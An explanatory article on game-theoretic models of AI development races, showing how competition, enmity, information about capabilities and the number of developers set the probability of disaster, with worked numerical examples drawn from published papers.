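# AI race models in which competition sets the probability of disaster, and how they relate to growth models

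## What does it mean for a model to produce the probability of an AI disaster?

AI race models are mathematical models of developers who compete to build a powerful artificial intelligence first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They belong to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. These models focus on the disaster probability, which is the chance that AI development ends in a catastrophe that destroys what the developers hoped to gain. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published one of the earliest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and by late 2026 economists were writing race models in which rivals adjust their speed over months or years.

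Growth models of AI describe how output and consumption change over time as AI does a rising share of the work. Takeoff models describe how fast AI capability rises once AI speeds up its own research. Many models of both kinds leave out disaster. When a model does include it, the way its probability enters the model matters a lot.

In the simplest case, the modeller chooses the probability directly, for example by assuming a 10 percent chance of disaster and calculating whether the benefits of AI justify that risk. Economists call a number fixed in advance like this exogenous. Some of the calculations in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) work in reverse, solving for the extinction risk at which a society would be indifferent between building transformative AI and going without it. This gives a limit on acceptable risk but doesn't predict how large the risk will be. An exogenous probability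 also stays the same whatever the developers do, so it can't reflect the effect of a merger or a treaty.

The alternative is to specify what each developer wants, what actions it can take and how dangerous each combination of actions would be, and then work out what the developers will choose. This makes the probability of disaster endogenous, meaning that it follows from choices inside the model, so we can use the model to study how competition affects it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a model of this type to conclude that the danger from artificial general intelligence depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on technical matters.

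### A race between two developers

A small game with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Developers A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it has a 75 percent chance of winning. The probability of disaster is 4 percent when both are careful, and each developer that goes fast adds 16 percentage points. If a disaster happens, both get nothing.

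A developer's expected payoff is the chance that no disaster happens, times its chance of winning, times 100. If A is fast and B is careful, A's expected payoff is 0.80 × 0.75 × 100 = 60.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | A 48, B 48; disaster 4% | A 20, B 60; disaster 20% |
| **A fast** | A 60, B 20; disaster 20% | A 32, B 32; disaster 36% |

If B is careful, A gets 48 by being careful and 60 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 20 by being careful and 32 by going fast. A does better by going fast in either case, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and the probability of disaster is 36 percent.

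That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. It is the only one in the table, because in every other cell a careful developer gains 12 by switching to fast. An equilibrium is a prediction of what the players will do, and it can be bad for all of them. Here both get 32 and would prefer 48, though neither is reckless or misinformed about the danger. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that real teams might reach such a point gradually, with each trimming its safety a little, then a little more as the others do the same.

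The modeller chose 36 percent as the probability of disaster if both developers go fast, but the game determines which combination of choices occurs. If a lone fast developer wins only 55 times in 100 instead of 75, going fast against a careful rival yields 44, less than the 48 from staying careful. Staying careful against a fast rival yields 36, more than the 32 from going fast. Both developers therefore stay careful, and the probability of disaster drops to 4 percent, even though the danger of each combination is unchanged. The switch happens at 60 wins in 100, so a modest error about the value of a head start could change the answer from 4 percent to 36 percent, or the reverse.

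A contest function is the rule that turns the players' efforts or arrival dates into chances of winning. In the invented game it consists of two numbers, 50 and 75, while published models use a formula. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a lab that arrives at date T has a chance of winning proportional to e^(−κT), where κ measures how much an early arrival counts. Each month of head start multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. If κ is zero, every lab has the same chance regardless of speed, and if κ is very large, the first to arrive wins almost surely. In Gan's main case, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5, which gives a lab a 71 percent chance of winning against a single rival.

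Economists judge how much of the danger comes from rivalry by comparing the equilibrium with the choice of a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone. The two developers' payoffs add up to 96 when both are careful, 80 when one is fast and 64 when both are fast. A planner who maximises the total therefore picks careful for both and accepts a 4 percent risk. The other 32 percentage points of risk in the equilibrium come from rivalry. This planner counts only the two developers' gains. Gan's benchmark, one common limit on research for every lab, also maximises only the labs' joint expected payoff and leaves out consumers and the losses of everyone else. A planner who counted the public as well could be more cautious, or less cautious if the public stood to gain a great deal from AI arriving early.

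The gap between planner and equilibrium in the table has two sources. If both developers start out careful and A speeds up while the odds of winning stay even, the extra danger lowers each developer's payoff from 48 to 40. A takes its own loss of 8 into account but ignores B's. An effect on others that the decision-maker ignores is an externality, and Gan calls this one the hazard externality. If the odds then move to 75 against 25 in A's favor, 20 shifts from B to A, but the total doesn't change because somebody was going to win the prize anyway. Compared with when both were careful, A is 12 better off and B is 28 worse off, a joint loss of 16. The fight over the prize has the larger effect in this game, because even if A counted B's loss of 8 from the extra danger in full, it would still come out 4 ahead by going fast.

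### Danger that builds up over time

A game with one decision treats all of AI development as a single moment. Models that run over months or years need a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of disaster in that period is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's example is a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a disaster probability of about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because disaster can strike in December only if it has not struck between January and November.

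The cumulative hazard nearly equals the probability of disaster when the risk is small, but the gap grows with the risk. A cumulative hazard of 0.69 corresponds to a disaster probability of 50 percent, 1.39 to 75 percent, and 2.77 to 94 percent. Doubling the cumulative hazard squares the chance of survival, so a one-in-four chance becomes one in sixteen. Modellers work with hazards because they can add them across months or developers.

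Small hazard rates also become serious if they last. At a tenth of a percent a month, the probability of disaster is 70 percent over a century, and disaster is eventually certain if the rate never falls. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), long-term survival requires the cumulative hazard to stay finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer.

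AI can be dangerous in two ways that depend differently on the speed of development. State hazard is the danger from AI of a given capability existing, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a higher capability, when a developer trains a system whose properties nobody yet knows. The distinction seems to go back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk*.

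Slowing down can raise the probability of disaster if the world spends longer in a dangerous state and the steps are no safer. Suppose, using invented numbers again, that developers have to cross a certain range of capability. State hazard is 1 percent a month throughout, and the advances add a total step hazard of 0.12 regardless of their pace. Crossing in 12 months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.24 and a disaster probability of 21 percent. Crossing in 24 months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.36 and a disaster probability of 30 percent.

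Delay lowers the probability of disaster only if something improves in the meantime. If the slower schedule gave safety research enough time to halve both hazards, the 24-month crossing would have a cumulative hazard of 0.18 and a 16 percent probability of disaster, lower than that of the fast crossing. Gan models this with a stock of safety knowledge that grows with time and lowers both hazards, and finds that without such learning neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The claim that haste is dangerous therefore depends on an assumption about how fast people learn to make AI safe, and a modeller can reach almost any conclusion about delay by changing that assumption.

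Researchers disagree about whether to model AI as a step risk or a state risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step, a single spike of danger, and adds that postponing it exposes humanity for longer to unrelated state risks such as asteroid strikes. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), an AI that has outpaced safety research stays dangerous until that research catches up, even if its developer pauses. A pause in this model therefore still carries AI risk, which it would not if the danger were purely a step.

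### The patent races of the 1980s

Most of this mathematics is older than the worry about AI. Around 1980 economists began to model firms racing for a patent, where the first to make a discovery takes the prize. In *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury 1979), identical firms each pay a sum at the start to buy a rate of discovery, the probability per unit of time of finding the invention. A firm's chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is a contest function. A firm with a rate of 2 percent a month therefore beats a single rival with 1 percent two times in three. Each firm spends more than would be best for the firms together, because it ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances, and too many firms enter. Adding a competitor makes every firm spend less, but the first discovery still comes sooner.

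Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition can lead firms to do more research than is best for society, and to do it too fast. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* attributes much of the waste to duplication. Some duplication is worthwhile when nobody knows which laboratory will succeed, but competing firms can produce too much of it.

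In Loury's race no firm can be ahead, because past research doesn't affect a firm's present chances of discovery. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) lets the rate of discovery rise with experience. If the patent is worth enough to cover one firm's research costs but not two firms', the firm with more experience will always be the first to reach the point at which continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. The other firm can foresee this, so it drops out at once, however small the head start. It stays in only if it can leapfrog the leader, which is possible, for example, when it can make an early breakthrough in a project with several stages or when the leader sees its progress only after a delay.

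Harris and Vickers obtained a similar result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), where the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. They added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) and found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap between them closes.

In patent race models, haste wastes money but endangers nobody. The public gets the invention, though perhaps earlier than was worth paying for. The hazard rate in the 1983 paper is the rate at which firms make discoveries. The exponential formula that now gives the chance of surviving AI development gave the chance that no firm had yet found the invention. Fudenberg, who also worked on the 1983 paper, and Koh point out that research in their AI race, unlike in the older races, creates a disaster hazard common to all the firms. A hasty firm can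 therefore destroy the prize as well as take it from its rival.

### Three families of models

Race models contain several developers and a possible disaster. Many growth and takeoff models contain neither. In these models, AI raises output or speeds up research, and no event can cut the process short. Other growth models include catastrophe but have only one decision-maker. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, for example, a planner decides how much consumption to give up to lower the hazard rate. The disaster probability in such a model can be as endogenous as in a race model, since it depends on the planner's choices, but competition does not affect it.

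The two-developer game illustrates how much the families of models can differ under identical assumptions about the technology. The probability of disaster is 36 percent when the developers race and 4 percent when a single planner decides. A growth model without catastrophe would leave the danger out of the table, and going fast would only be a quicker way to win the prize.

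## How does the original race model work?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model resembles the game between A and B, but the AI developers in it differ in ability and can choose any level of precaution from none to total. Armstrong and colleagues released it as a technical report in 2013 and published it in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016.

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could build an AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level, regardless of the precautions the losing teams took.

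A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity and runs from 0 to 1. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The game between A and B had enmity 1, since the loser got nothing whether or not there was a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

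Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. A team that gives up all its safety adds 1 to its score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with giving up safety. If μ is 10, differences in capability usually decide the race. If μ is 0.5, a team can overtake any fully careful rival by giving up half its safety.

A planner in charge of all the teams would choose total safety, because some team wins in any case and the model contains no reward for getting AI sooner. The probability of disaster would then be zero, so all the danger in the model comes from rivalry between the teams.

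### When nobody knows any capability

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams are then in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

We can find s by working out what a team gains and loses when it lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many teams there are. With more rivals, the team is less likely to be near the front, but if it is, a rival is more likely to be just ahead of it, and these two effects cancel. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = se, so the team gains ε × se/μ. But its AI is now less safe in the races it would have won anyway, which is a loss of ε/n.

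In equilibrium the gain and the cost must be equal, so se/μ = 1/n, and

s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ is at least en.

The disaster probability is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With two teams (n = 2), enmity e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the disaster probability is 25 percent.

In the model, a team may not know its own capability. Armstrong and his co-authors justify this by arguing that AI researchers know what resources and knowledge they have, but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. That was easier to argue in 2013 than it is now, when developers sell general-purpose AI systems and can compare them.

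### When each team knows only its own

When each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', it chooses a safety level s(x) that depends on x. More capable teams still score higher, so the most capable team wins. A team with capability x therefore wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1).

A team that cuts its safety by ε loses ε times its probability of winning. This loss is very small for a weak team, because it hardly ever wins. The gain from the cut depends on how close together the rivals' scores are. If safety rises with capability at the rate s′, each extra unit of capability adds only 1 − s′ to a team's score. A cut of ε therefore takes a team past every rival that is ahead of it by up to ε/(1 − s′) in capability.

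Setting gain equal to cost and cancelling what they have in common leaves

s × e(n − 1) = x(1 − s′).

A rule of the form s = ax solves this if a × e(n − 1) = 1 − a, which gives a = 1/K, where K = 1 + e(n − 1). A team with capability x below K therefore chooses s(x) = x/K, and a team with a capability of K or more chooses total safety.

The disaster probability is the average of 1 − s(x) over the possible capabilities of the winner, which is the best of n draws:

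- 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ is below K
- (K/μ)^n/(n + 1) if μ is K or more.

With two teams and enmity 1, K is 2 and each team's safety level is half its capability. The higher of two capabilities drawn between 0 and 1.5 is 1.0 on average, so the winner's average safety level is 0.5 and the disaster probability is 50 percent.

The probability of disaster is twice as high as when the teams know nothing. One reason is that stronger teams use part of their advantage for safety, which brings the scores closer together. The scores now lie between 0 and 0.75, a range half as wide as before, so a team that cuts safety slightly overtakes twice as many rivals.

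### When every team knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up, or overtake by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. The runner-up does better by overtaking if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

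The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake, or total safety if the gap is at least e. The runner-up stays level with the leader by choosing a safety level of Δ/e − Δ. When enmity is 1, the runner-up takes no precautions and the leader's safety level equals its lead, Δ.

Averaging 1 − s over all possible gaps gives a disaster probability of

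- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e
- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) if μ is e or more.

The extra term is needed because the winner is already completely safe when its lead reaches e, so a larger lead can't reduce the risk further. With two teams, μ = 1.5 and an enmity of 1, the average lead is 0.5. That alone would give a 50 percent probability of disaster, and the extra term raises it to about 52 percent.

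### What the numbers show

The table gives the disaster probability for μ = 1.5.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. A higher μ also reduces it, because cutting corners then gains less. When μ is near 0, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

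Total ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as it is in both rows with enmity 0.5. The paper's abstract leaves out this exception and states that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own, though Armstrong and his co-authors note the exception in the body. Most of the increase in danger comes from teams learning about their own capabilities. With two teams and enmity 1, learning about themselves adds 25 percentage points, and learning about the rival adds only 2 more.

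The order of the last two columns depends on enmity because halving enmity makes a known leader much more willing to choose total safety. With public information, the lead a team needs before it chooses total safety falls by half, from 1 to 0.5. With private information and two teams, the capability it needs falls by only a quarter, from 2 to 1.5. The reversal also occurs only at low values of μ. For two teams with enmity 0.5, public information becomes the more dangerous case once μ is above about 1.67.

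At high μ, the danger falls faster as μ rises if capabilities are private than if they are public. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. The probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μ^n. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the two best teams are close in capability, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

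### More teams can mean less danger

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and when they know everyone's, unless the race is already perfectly safe. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, K is 1.5, so any team with a capability below 1.5 takes some risk. The probability that the better team falls below 1.5 is 0.3 squared, or 9 percent. The disaster probability averages one in three in those cases, or 3 percent overall.

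With five teams, K rises to 3, so teams of middling ability also start to take risks. But the strongest team's ability falls below 3 only 8 percent of the time. The probability of disaster in those cases averages one in six, so the overall probability is 1.3 percent. Adding teams makes each team more careless, but it also makes the winner much more likely to be strong enough to be careful. In this example, the first effect outweighs the second when μ is below about 3.8.

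If the same teams knew each other's capabilities, going from two teams to five would raise the disaster probability from 10 to 22 percent, because the leader's average lead would be much smaller. Splitting up large developers therefore makes sense in this model only if the new teams know little about one another, and former colleagues probably know a lot. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend encouraging teams to merge.

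They also recommend reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the model to study a more formal approach, in which firms promise in advance that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because some of the prize goes to causes the loser also values. If the winner donates a share τ, and firms consider a donation to be a fraction d as bad as a disaster, the race proceeds as if enmity were e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

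For two firms with public capabilities, enmity 1, μ = 1.5 and d = 0.5, a promise to give away half the profits lowers the effective enmity to 0.67 and the disaster probability from 52 to 38 percent. A promise to give away everything lowers the disaster probability to zero. It also raises each firm's expected payoff, before anyone knows who is ahead, from 0.24 to 0.50, even though the winner keeps nothing. The weakness of such promises is enforcement, because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a firm that has just won such a prize might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

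### How much rests on the assumptions?

In the model, the teams choose their safety levels once and at the same time. But if a race is slow enough for teams to cut safety gradually, they also have time to change course. A developer's leaders might spend much more on safety if they came to believe that their next system could be catastrophic. Learning about their own progress would then make them more careful. This weakens the claim that it is dangerous for teams to know their own progress, and that danger accounts for most of the information effect in the table.

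Each unit of safety also reduces a team's speed by one unit, so total safety always reduces it by exactly 1. Changing that amount would have the same effect as changing μ, so fixing it matters less than it seems to. If total safety reduced speed by half as much, the two-team race with enmity 1 would behave as if μ were 3 instead of 1.5, and the three disaster probabilities would fall from 25, 50 and 52 percent to 0, 15 and 30 percent. Armstrong and his co-authors write that there is little anyone can do about the importance of capability, since the technology largely determines it, though they suggest steering research towards approaches that reward risk-taking less. In the model, research that made precautions slow teams down less would bring the same benefit.

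The assumption that total safety is possible is harder to defend. A developer may not know which precautions would work, in which case no sacrifice of speed would raise s to 1. The zeros in the table and the planner's perfect record both depend on this assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) gives governments only two options, a complete pause with no risk or a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They cannot reduce the risk by racing more carefully.

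The model doesn't include time. A race that lasts one year has the same disaster probability as one that lasts twenty, and nobody learns how to make AI safer along the way, so the model can't show whether delay helps. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that may deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to reduce its dangers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the state that is behind is not very capable, that state refrains from using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. The chance to learn gives a weak competitor a reason to wait, though not every competitor does.

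Each team's capability is also fixed at the start, so no team can buy more of it, whereas in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model the danger depends partly on the developers' resources.

Disaster is equally bad for every team, and at enmity 1 losing to a team whose AI works is just as bad, so a team that expects to lose doesn't mind whether the winner's AI works or destroys everything. That may be a fair description of a government that expects a victorious rival to crush it, but it seems a poor one of a company whose staff would survive a competitor's success and not a catastrophe. People outside the race have no payoffs in the model, though they would bear most of the loss.

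Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let two states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suggest that democracies mind more than autocracies do, by analogy with research on military casualties. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy, because the autocracy minds a disaster less.

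The model also leaves out customers. Car makers fit air bags partly because buyers want them, and a developer known for accidents or privacy breaches could lose business to a more careful one. Safety would then raise a team's score over some range instead of always lowering it. Companies also sell AI systems throughout the race, so a bad product can hurt a developer long before the finish. The omission is serious for ordinary failures, which customers can see and punish, but less so for the disaster in the model, which happens once and leaves no customers. Companies and governments can also protect their reputations by hiding accidents, as the Soviet authorities tried to do in the first days after Chernobyl.

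The model's algebra is not specific to AI, and Armstrong and his co-authors say that it applies to other technology races with a large advantage for the winner. However, it fits some of them badly. Coming second in the race for nuclear weapons was not nearly as bad as nuclear war, so enmity in the model's sense was fairly low, and the countries that built the bomb could have been about as well off if nobody had. The model fits AI better to the extent that success would bring enormous benefits and failure would destroy them.

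### Is information really dangerous?

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace that certainty with a contest function that leaves room for luck. If the two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is decided by a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model turns into the 2013 one. At m = 6, a state that gives up a tenth of its safety against an otherwise equal rival wins 65 percent of the time.

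Luck makes a large difference when two states know they are equally capable. In the 2013 model, the gap between them is zero, so the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. If luck also affects the race, a state that lowers its safety level s by ε raises its chance of winning by εm/4, and each extra win is worth se, where e is enmity. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(me). With e = 1, both states therefore choose total safety if m is 2 or less. The probability of disaster is 50 percent at m = 4 and 80 percent at m = 10.

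Emery-Xu and his co-authors agree with the 2013 paper that the race is safest, or at least no more dangerous, when states don't know even their own capabilities. They also find that lower enmity makes the race safer. In their main example, with enmity 0.9 and μ = 1.44, a race between states that don't know their capabilities is completely safe up to a decisiveness (m) of about 4.8. The disaster probability is about 5 percent at m = 6 and approaches 20 percent as luck's effect on the outcome disappears.

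They differ from it on whether states should know each other's capabilities. In the same example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The 2013 formulas give a risk of almost exactly 49 percent in both cases at these values, so the differences at lower values of m come from luck. The crossing point would move with a different μ or enmity, so the number 6 has no special significance.

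The crossing happens because luck reduces recklessness more in some competitors than in others. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from states that know they are nearly level. They gain the most from a small cut in safety, so they lose most of their incentive to make one when luck also affects who wins. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they expect to lose. A little luck hardly changes their prospects, so they stay reckless for longer as the role of luck grows.

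(In the limit without luck, Emery-Xu and his co-authors print the condition for public information to be more dangerous as μ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e). The 2013 formulas give a square where they have a cube, and the square produces the threshold of 1.67 mentioned above.)

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a state that is behind may run dangerous tests too. Suppose two states don't know their capabilities, enmity is 1, μ is 1.5 and luck plays no part. If only the winner's safety matters, the disaster probability is 25 percent, as in the table. If the winner's and the loser's safety count equally, it rises to 62.5 percent, because each state gets only half the benefit of its own precautions when it wins and so takes half as many. At lower enmity, a weak state has a reason to be careful even if it expects to lose, but Emery-Xu and his co-authors find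 that the incentive to take fewer precautions is stronger.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors draw on a few historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built intercontinental missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 to its own 40. They argue that accurate public knowledge might have prevented this race. They use Sputnik as an example of knowledge having the opposite effect. Its launch in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were closely behind, and a satellite programme that Eisenhower had given low priority became urgent. South Africa, by contrast, assembled nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 without setting off a race.

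These cases fit the theory loosely. They show who raced and who didn't, but give little evidence of how many precautions anyone gave up. Fear of being behind also can't fully explain the American buildup, because the United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead and still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that the behaviour of AI companies contradicts the 2013 model, since leading labs publish results about their capabilities and still invest heavily in safety. They explain this by arguing that the race is not very decisive. But the 2013 model also predicts careful behaviour if enmity is low or the leader is far ahead, and customer demand would have the same effect, so the labs' behaviour doesn't favour one explanation over the others. They also warn readers against putting too much weight on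 any single model, including theirs.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors advise sharing information about capabilities while progress is uncertain and being more wary of doing so near the end of a race. Following this advice requires knowing how decisive the race is, and nobody has measured that parameter, m, for AI. They suggest that states will think a race decisive when they expect rapid and predictable progress, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it put speed ahead of caution. In 2023 they described talk of imminent human-level AI as hype and cited a survey in which experts thought it was decades away. AI has advanced much faster since then,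 so by their reasoning developers probably see the race as more decisive now, which strengthens the case for secrecy in their model.

That case depends on each state choosing only once. If developers can watch each other and respond, secrecy has another drawback. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to sustain a slower pace, and in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) less timely information leads firms to push a dangerous technology further.

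## When does racing pay, and for whom?

In several later race models, competitors can spend money to move faster, or disaster is worse for them than any defeat. These models can show what happens when firms get more money or more rivals, and whether a competitor would stop racing if the potential disaster were bad enough.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while investing in safety lowers the probability of disaster but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

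A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each firm spends a share *a* of its resources on speed, and if it wins, its AGI causes a disaster with probability *a*. A firm gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if another firm does, and −1 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. Firms discount later payoffs by 5 percent a year. If every firm spent all its resources on speed, AGI would take a year on average.

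A firm that speeds up a little is more likely to win now instead of letting the race continue. Winning now is worth (1 − a) − a, or 1 − 2a, and a continuing race is worth U, the firm's expected payoff in equilibrium. The cost of speeding up is 2a, because the firm's AGI becomes more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway, and a disaster in place of a success costs it 2. Setting 1 − 2a − U equal to 2a gives

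a = (1 − U)/4.

A firm spends more on speed when its expected payoff from the race, U, is lower. Extra rivals lower U because each firm wins less often but still suffers from every disaster.

| Firms sharing the same pool | Disaster probability | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 21.4% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 |
| 6 | 28.5% | −0.14 |

The critical market size in this example is three firms. Firms expect to gain from AGI if fewer than three compete. With more than three, they expect to lose and would all prefer that nobody built it, but they race anyway. With six firms, each expects to lose 0.14. A firm that dropped out while the others carried on would expect to lose 0.24, because it would still suffer any disaster but could no longer win. Dziuda gave UChicago Harris (2026) the same explanation for why firms would race for something with a negative expected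 value.

The critical size also determines whether extra resources make the race safer. In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the disaster probability in a small market and raises it in a large one. A likely reason, based on the formula for a, is that more resources end the race sooner, so firms discount its result less. This raises U and makes firms more careful if they expect a gain, but lowers U and makes them more reckless if they expect a loss. In the example, going from very scarce to almost unlimited resources lowers the disaster probability from 25 to 20 percent with two firms, and raises it from 25 to 29.4 percent with six.

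Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, rather than only restricting their resources. This advice depends on the critical market size, above which extra resources do not help. In the simplified version of the model, the critical size is 2 + 1/D, where D is a firm's loss from disaster divided by the value of the prize. If the loss is ten times the prize, the critical size is 2.1, so extra resources do not help in a market of three firms.

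Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer course, because its rivals then slow down too. A cautious public project can have a similar effect. They use the model to explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the race, since rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure on each firm. But a firm that wanted to keep out newcomers might also call for regulation, so the calls alone are weak evidence for the model.

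### Can more rivals make a race safer?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of players a year before he wrote the resource model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the 2025 model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Disaster strikes if the least restricted technology passes a critical level that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions raise a player's chance of winning it.

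A player with tighter restrictions than its rival can loosen them up to the rival's level without adding any danger, because only the least restricted technology matters. All the players therefore end up at the same level, and the one that values winning most determines how reckless that level is. (Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too, since one player's caution is useless if another has none. Polborn assumes that the players settle on the safest equilibrium.)

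If danger rises in proportion to the looseness of the restrictions, the disaster probability in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)),

where N is the number of players, π is the value of the prize relative to the cost of disaster, and α measures how strongly looser restrictions affect who wins. The table uses a prize worth a tenth of what a disaster costs.

| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
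|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A lone developer would take no risk, because it would win the prize anyway. The danger is greatest with two developers and falls with each additional one, at least as long as the prize is worth no more than the loss from disaster.

The two results differ because the models differ in when a player's carelessness harms that player. In Polborn's model, a player that goes beyond its rivals raises the risk of disaster whether or not it wins the prize. Extra rivals make a small advantage less likely to win the prize but leave the disaster just as bad for the player, so the player gains less from being reckless. In the simplified resource model, a firm's carelessness matters only if that firm wins. With six firms, each wins one time in six, so each bears less of the risk it creates.

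Polborn's assumption seems closer to an industry in which many companies sell powerful systems at once. But he also assumes that the same unknown limit applies to everyone, so five equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one. If each developer's risk were independent, two developers with a 6.7 percent risk each would create a combined risk of 13 percent, and five with 4.5 percent each would create one of 21 percent. Adding developers would then raise the total risk even though each one had become more careful.

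Polborn's historical example is the fear in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which corresponds to a prize worth nothing. He later said that he would stop the project if the probability of ignition was more than about three in a million. The calculated probability was slightly lower, and the project went on. Polborn calls that precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right model.

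### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

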